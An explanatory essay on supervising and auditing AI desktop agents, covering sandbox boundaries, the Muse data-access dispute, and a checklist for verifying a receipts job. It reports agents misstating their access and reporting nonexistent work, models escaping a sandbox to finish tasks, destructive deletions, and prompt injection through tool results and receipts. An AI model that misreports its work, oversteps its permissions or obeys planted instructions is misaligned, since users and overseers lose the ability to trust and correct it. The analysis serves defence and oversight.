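The two products can treat the same action differently. Suppose an assistant runs a command that deletes blurred scans from a folder where it has permission to write. In Claude Code, the command goes to the classifier. In Codex, it doesn't go to Auto-review, because the sandbox already permits it. OpenAI says Auto-review changes only who reviews a request, so it can't catch anything the sandbox settings allow.

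OpenAI's reviewer also gets more information, since it receives tool results and can look up missing facts. That should help in cases like the job called "abc123", but it also means that instructions planted in a tool result can reach the reviewer. OpenAI found during testing that people could mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and both companies say their checks don't guarantee safety.

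### Does a tighter boundary permit looser supervision?

Anthropic argues that when an assistant can reach very little, its user can afford to check it less. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The purpose of supervision is to keep the harm an assistant might do at an acceptable level.
2. A boundary limits that harm even when nobody is watching.
3. Whatever harm remains possible inside the boundary is small, or the user can undo it.
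4. So a user with a tight enough boundary can check less often without accepting too much risk.

The first two steps are sound if the boundary can't be bypassed and covers everything the assistant can do. Whether the third is sound depends on what the user has put inside the boundary.

Anthropic's main evidence is that its sandbox reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. This shows that a sandbox can replace most prompts, which matters if people approve nearly all of them anyway. It doesn't show that less harm occurred, because the number of prompts measures only interruptions, and turning prompts off would reduce them by 100%.

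The most obvious objection is that Claude can do harm inside the folder. Nick Davidov's photos were in a place where he had asked Claude to work, so even a perfect folder boundary wouldn't have protected them. The third step holds for the employee because her folder contains copies of the scans, but it would fail if she connected the originals.

Connectors cast doubt on the second step, because an assistant confined to one folder can still email a receipt to the wrong person if it has access to her Gmail. The leak through Anthropic's own approved domain showed that data can get out even when a network filter is working.

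The argument is even weaker for screen control, because neither the sandbox nor Claude's usual permission checks cover clicks. The only boundary is the list of approved programs, which doesn't limit what the assistant does inside the accounting program. The argument therefore doesn't justify the employee looking away while the assistant fills in the claim.

Another problem is that, in practice, people loosen supervision whether or not they have a boundary. Salerno and colleagues found that 82.2% of practitioners were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, which fits the argument. But Wu, Wermke and colleagues tested 110 pairings of a development activity with a safeguard and found none in which developers who gave agents more autonomy used the safeguard significantly more often. These developers did, however, approve actions without close review more often.

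The employee could approve a plan for the renaming and the spreadsheet, then let the assistant work through the folder of copies without further prompts. The claim needs a different approach. Anthropic recommends its "Manually approve" setting when mistakes would be hard to undo, but that setting helps little if clicks bypass the permission checks. If the assistant stops at the saved draft instead, the employee only has to check the amounts and dates on the form.

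## How users can tell what an assistant did

When the employee comes back to her desk, she finds 120 renamed receipts, a spreadsheet with a total at the bottom and a message that the job is finished. She may still want to know what the assistant changed, what it read, what left her computer and, if something looks odd, whether she or the assistant did it. She would need more than one kind of record to find out all four.

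### What each kind of evidence can answer

| Evidence | What it changed | What it read | What left the computer | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | Yes, for the files compared | No | No | No |
| Log of tool calls and commands | Direct edits, but not always what a script did | Files opened by name, but not always those a script opened | Uploads and messages sent by tool call | Yes, if the log covers only the assistant |
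| Network log | No | No | Destination, time and size, but rarely the content | Sometimes the program |
| Screenshots or recording | Whatever was visible | Whatever was visible | Only if the sending was visible | Not reliably, on a shared desktop |
| Finished result | The final state | Occasional clues | No | No |
| Assistant's own account | A claim to check | A claim to check | A claim to check | A claim to check |

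A diff is the best evidence of what changed, because it comes from the files themselves rather than from anyone's description. But it requires an earlier copy and shows only the net difference between two moments. It leaves out a temporary file that the assistant created and then deleted, and it includes any changes the user made during the job, such as correcting a file name, alongside the assistant's.

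Reading a file leaves no diff. If the assistant opened a forgotten passwords.txt and sent its contents to a stranger, the folder would look the same afterwards. Some file systems record when each file was last opened, but many update that time only occasionally, and a backup program can change it too.

A log of tool calls can show which files an assistant asked to read, because each request names the file. The log is much less informative when the assistant runs scripts. An entry for "python3 rename.py" shows that the script ran, but not which files it opened. To find that out, a user would need the text of the script as it was at the time, or an operating system record of every file it requested. The reports Microsoft offers for its process containers list refused requests, so they wouldn't include a read that the rules allowed.

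Network logs are also incomplete because encryption usually hides the content. In a cloud session, the traffic from Claude's code starts on Anthropic's servers, so a monitor on the employee's computer records only the desktop app exchanging data with Anthropic. The same kind of exchange happens whenever Claude opens a receipt.

The finished result is the easiest evidence to check, but it usually shows little about how the assistant produced it. The dispute over Meta's Muse was an exception. It began when Muse made a suggestion based on information its user thought it couldn't access.

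### The Muse dispute of September 2026

Jason Aten, a technology columnist for *Inc.*, installed Muse on his iPhone and on a Mac mini he keeps for testing new agents, according to *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* (Tom's Hardware). Moments after he texted his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles, about the new iPhones, Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* (TechRadar) reports that Muse also mentioned a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten said he had never given Muse permission to read his messages and remembered refusing it.

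When a Mac user asked Muse how it got its information, it replied that it received the text of a notification banner when one appeared on his Mac, according to El Comercio's *Nueva acusación contra Muse*. *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) quotes another part of the answer from The Verge: "I saw the notification previews, not your message history."

Aten then found evidence that Muse had been syncing the Mac's Messages database and had reached row 187,462. El Comercio describes this as an upload of more than 187,000 rows, while Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace* refers more cautiously to thousands of items. A row number is only a position in a table, so on its own it doesn't show where the sync started or whether Muse copied every earlier row. It is still strong evidence against Muse's explanation, because a few notification banners wouldn't leave such a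 trace. As Centrum.cz points out, the trace doesn't show how Muse got access.

David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, acknowledged that Muse had misdescribed its access and that notification banners weren't the real source, but Meta did not concede that Muse had lacked permission. Singleton said that reading Messages was optional and required both Full Disk Access in macOS and a Messages connector in Muse. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone repeated this on 30 September in a post quoted by The Straits Times, writing, "It can't read your Messages unless you do this."

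Aten objected that Singleton seemed to imply that Aten had approved everything. He said that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse wasn't in the macOS list of programs that could have it.

Two developers tested whether Muse could have read the Messages database without being granted Full Disk Access. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, added code to his own Mac app to read the database, and macOS blocked it. He also tried going through Terminal, in case Muse had used another program that already had Full Disk Access. That brought up a system prompt, which he thought Aten would have noticed. Jeff Johnson recorded Muse's first-run screens in a virtual machine and found that an app can only open the settings page, where the user has to grant Full Disk Access by hand. He concluded that if Muse did upload the database, Aten must have granted access at some point.

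These tests make a forgotten or misunderstood permission more likely, but they can't rule out an unknown flaw in macOS. In *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Heer (2026) reads Aten's later account as suggesting that he turned Full Disk Access on and then off again, and that Muse could still read his messages afterwards. Heer stresses that Aten doesn't say this outright and that the sequence of events is confusing. If this reading is right, macOS itself may have a security problem. A copy of the database that Muse made earlier couldn't explain the notification, which was about a conversation that had just taken place.

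The timing makes it somewhat less likely that Aten simply forgot. Centrum.cz dates the notification to 19 September, one day after TechCrunch reported the Mac app's release, so he would have set up the app very recently. He could still have misunderstood a settings page, an explanation Tsai (2026) considers possible in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*.

The second setting is in dispute too. Aten says he declined to connect Messages but later found it enabled in Muse's settings. Meta's software controls that connector, whereas macOS controls Full Disk Access. The security researcher Patrick Wardle pointed out that Full Disk Access alone makes the chats technically readable. According to TecnoAndroid's *macOS, Apple cambia l’Accesso completo al disco dopo il caso Muse*, Meta's press office answered this objection by repeating Singleton's statement word for word. Meta says Muse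 can't read messages without the connector, but users are relying on Meta's code to follow that setting.

Both sides could be partly right. Aten might have granted Full Disk Access without realising what it covered, and the connector might have turned on despite his refusal. Centrum.cz also lists an interface error, a misreading of the database evidence and a genuine bug as possible explanations, and says that only an independent forensic analysis or a repeat of the incident could decide between them.

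A record of when each setting changed, and whether a person changed it, would settle most of the argument about permission. A record of the upload would show how much data Muse uploaded. When Meta launched Muse, it promised an audit trail and a separate system called Sentinel. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse can propose an action, but Sentinel determines whether to allow it, block it or ask the user. Sentinel's records would therefore be much better evidence of what Muse had permission to do than Muse's own answer when asked.

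Apple responded in October with plans for clearer consent to Full Disk Access. Tsai points out that even with clearer consent, a program might request access for the user's mail and then tamper with a Time Machine backup, and macOS would give the user no way to find out.

The same gap makes other companies' assurances hard to check. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search and send messages on a Mac, and it also needs Full Disk Access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI says ChatGPT doesn't begin reading conversations just because the plugin is on. A user who wanted to confirm that would face Aten's problem, and the people who message that user wouldn't know the plugin was there.

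### What an assistant's own account is worth

TechRadar said that Muse lied to Aten, while Reece thinks Muse made up the explanation without intending to deceive. The published evidence doesn't settle which is right. Either way, users have a practical problem, because a false explanation can be as fluent and specific as a true one.

A language model cannot directly inspect the software around it. If the harness adds a message's text to the prompt without identifying its source, any answer the model gives about that source is a guess. It is unclear whether this happened with Muse. Because the same limitation could affect any assistant, it is better to check access and permissions in the software that enforces them.

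Agents also make mistakes about their own work. The agent in the Audacity test reported an export that didn't exist, and Claude deleted Nick Davidov's photos after misidentifying their folder as empty. Asking either agent for a summary wouldn't have helped, because the summary would have repeated the same mistake.

An assistant's account of its work can also mislead by leaving something out. If the assistant couldn't read three faded receipts and skipped them, "I've added up your receipts" would sound complete, but the total would be wrong.

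She can make such an omission easier to detect by asking the assistant to list every receipt it couldn't read, skipped or guessed at. She can then open those files to check. An empty list doesn't prove there were no problems, but if row 47 of the spreadsheet is blank and the list doesn't mention it, she knows the account is incomplete.

### Is work on the screen easier to follow?

Zhang and colleagues, in a 2025 comparison from Microsoft, count transparency as an advantage of screen control because the user can see each step. Someone who doesn't know how to code can follow a form being filled in, but may not understand even a script of a few lines. The argument is convincing for a short job with the user present, such as entering one expense claim.

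This depends on the user watching, though, and current products often make that unlikely. Part of the appeal of an assistant is that the user can do something else while it works. On recent Macs, Claude works in background windows by default, so the employee could be writing an email while Claude fills in the accounting form behind it.

Long jobs on the screen are harder to review. At the 16.5 seconds per step that Wei and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4, a three-hour job takes about 650 steps. If the assistant keeps a screenshot of each step and the employee spends five seconds on each, the review takes nearly an hour. She would also have to notice a wrong digit in one of hundreds of similar screenshots. By contrast, the diff for a folder of 120 renamed files has 120 entries, which she can sort or search.

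Having another model review the recording only partly solves the problem. The model that Wei and colleagues used to judge runs from their screenshots tended to miss small errors. It also can't see whether a program saved the claim or where a button sent the data. If an agent can use both commands and the screen but does most of the work through commands, as GPT-5.5 did in one test, a screen recording may show hardly any of that work.

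Screenshots record what the assistant could see, an advantage that the transparency argument usually leaves out. If the software keeps every screenshot it sent to the model, the employee can check whether a colleague's bank details were ever in view, which she could not learn from a diff. The screenshots are an incomplete record if the assistant also receives accessibility data or the underlying text of a web page, and storing them creates another copy of any bank details they show.

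Anthropic doesn't expect users to follow every step with either kind of assistant. It tells them to watch for patterns, such as Claude opening files or websites they didn't mention, or the task growing beyond what they asked for. For scheduled tasks, which run in the cloud with nobody watching, it recommends checking the output after each run, and users can review past runs on a "Scheduled" page. Seeing each step is therefore most useful when there are few steps and the user is there to stop one.

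### What a company's logs can and can't show

Companies often have another source of evidence, *endpoint detection and response* (EDR) software, which runs on employees' computers and monitors which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact. Isolating an assistant can hide its activity from this software. When Cowork ran in a virtual machine, EDR software could detect that the virtual machine was running but not what Claude did inside it. When security teams asked why, Anthropic answered that the barrier confining Claude also blocked their software. Cloud sessions also hide this activity, because the code doesn't run on the employee's computer.

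Anthropic's remedy is to export event logs through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending records between systems. In May 2026, it said administrators could retrieve these logs afterwards, and conceded that this wasn't the same as live monitoring. According to its current guidance, owners of Team and Enterprise plans can stream Cowork events to their own monitoring tools. Streaming helps a company react sooner, but the records still come from the vendor's software, so the export doesn't restore the independent observation that EDR software provides. Anthropic doesn't offer the export to an employee using her own Pro plan.

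An attack can look normal even in a complete log. Suppose hidden text in one receipt causes the assistant to upload the others. The assistant uses a tool it has permission to use, contacts a domain on the allowlist, and gets a reply that the upload succeeded. Anthropic says the log would then contain only a successful, authorised call, with no sign that anything went wrong. It therefore prefers to inspect tool output before it reaches the model, even though this slows the work.

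Whether a log shows signs of a leak depends on what it includes. In the leak of property documents through Anthropic's own domain, the upload used the attacker's key. A log that recorded only the domain would have missed this, but one that also identified the receiving account could have exposed it. The server alone couldn't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's software. A useful log therefore has to link the outgoing call to the session, the account and the content the assistant had read just before.

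Logs can also fail to show whether the user or the assistant acted. If the assistant submits a claim with the employee's login, the accounting system records her name. Microsoft's separate agent accounts would fix this only for actions that Windows itself records under those accounts. Cowork's virtual machine received its own limited token for each session, which Anthropic could revoke without affecting the user's login. Anthropic hasn't decided whether agents should generally have their own identity or act as an extension of the user, and suggests the answer may be a mixture. For now, Anthropic's guidance is that the user is responsible for everything Claude does on her behalf, including purchases and messages. An employee who disputes a claim therefore has a strong interest in a record that separates her clicks from the assistant's.

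### Keeping the audit trail out of reach

An audit trail is only useful if it survives the events it records. In the junction accident, Claude's clean-up script deleted most of the project's Git history along with the files. Claude did not intend to hide anything, but the history was in a folder that the script could reach. A log file on the employee's desktop would be exposed in the same way.

A hijacked assistant might also delete the log if the attacker told it to. A capable assistant can cross a boundary even without an attacker. Anthropic says its models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task. The log is therefore better protected if the assistant's account lacks permission to change it than if the assistant is only told not to.

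The software that carries out the actions should write the log, because entries written by the model are just more self-reports. It should then promptly send each entry to storage where the assistant can't add or delete anything. The accounting system's own history of a claim meets this standard fairly well if the system runs on the employer's server and the employee's login can't edit the history. Her browser history doesn't, because an assistant that controls her browser can clear it.

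Protecting the log from deletion doesn't make its contents safe to read. A log of everything an assistant read will include any instructions an attacker planted in that material. If a user asks a second assistant to summarise the log, those instructions go into the second assistant's prompt too.

### Checking the receipts job

The employee can do most of the checking quickly if she prepares for it. The steps below apply if she connects a folder of copies, as before, and enters the claim in a separate session.

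1. **Copy the folder and note the time.** The assistant works on the copies, so the originals serve as the "before" version. Writing down when each session starts and ends will later help her separate its actions from her own in the accounting system's history.

2. **Count the files and rows.** There should still be 120 scans and 120 rows of expenses. If the spreadsheet is in the same folder, the total number of files will be 121. A count of 119 scans suggests that one receipt replaced another. A correct count rules out only the simplest losses, because a missing scan and an accidental duplicate would cancel out.

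3. **Read the diff by content.** A comparison by file name will list 120 missing files and 120 new ones, which isn't much use. A comparison tool that matches files by their contents can pair each original with its renamed copy. It does this with a *checksum*, a short code calculated from the file's data that renaming leaves unchanged. Every original should have one match. If she scanned the same receipt twice as separate images, the two will normally have different checksums, so she should look for repeated purchases in the spreadsheet as well.

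4. **Check the total twice.** First, the formula should cover every row, including the last. Then the result needs comparing with a figure that didn't come from the assistant, such as her card statement. If the spreadsheet says $1,860 and the statement says $1,910, she is looking for a misread amount, a missing receipt or a purchase that shouldn't be on the claim. Without an outside figure, the first check confirms only that the assistant added up its own numbers correctly.

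5. **Sample the originals.** She opens some original scans and compares the date, shop and amount with the new file name and the row in the spreadsheet. If *d* of the 120 rows are wrong and she picks *n* at random, her chance of finding at least one error is 1 − C(120 − *d*, *n*) / C(120, *n*), where C counts the possible selections. With 20 checks, the chance is 90% if 12 rows are wrong and 67% if 6 are, but only 17% if there is a single mistake. She should therefore look at the largest amounts and the faintest scans as well, since random sampling is poor at finding one expensive error.

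6. **Look for anything that left.** The session's list of tool calls should contain no website, connector or upload that the job didn't need. She can also check her email's sent folder and the recent activity in any account she had connected. If the code ran on her own computer, a network monitor can add the addresses it contacted. For a cloud session she depends on Anthropic's record, and her scans will have gone to Anthropic's servers in any case.

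7. **Reopen the claim.** The amount and status in the accounting system should match what she approved, and its history should contain one submission, at a time she can account for.

If the sixth step shows an upload she doesn't recognise, she should save the session's record before asking the assistant about it. The answer may point her to the right file, but she should treat it as Aten treated Muse's and compare it with whatever the computer and the receiving service recorded.
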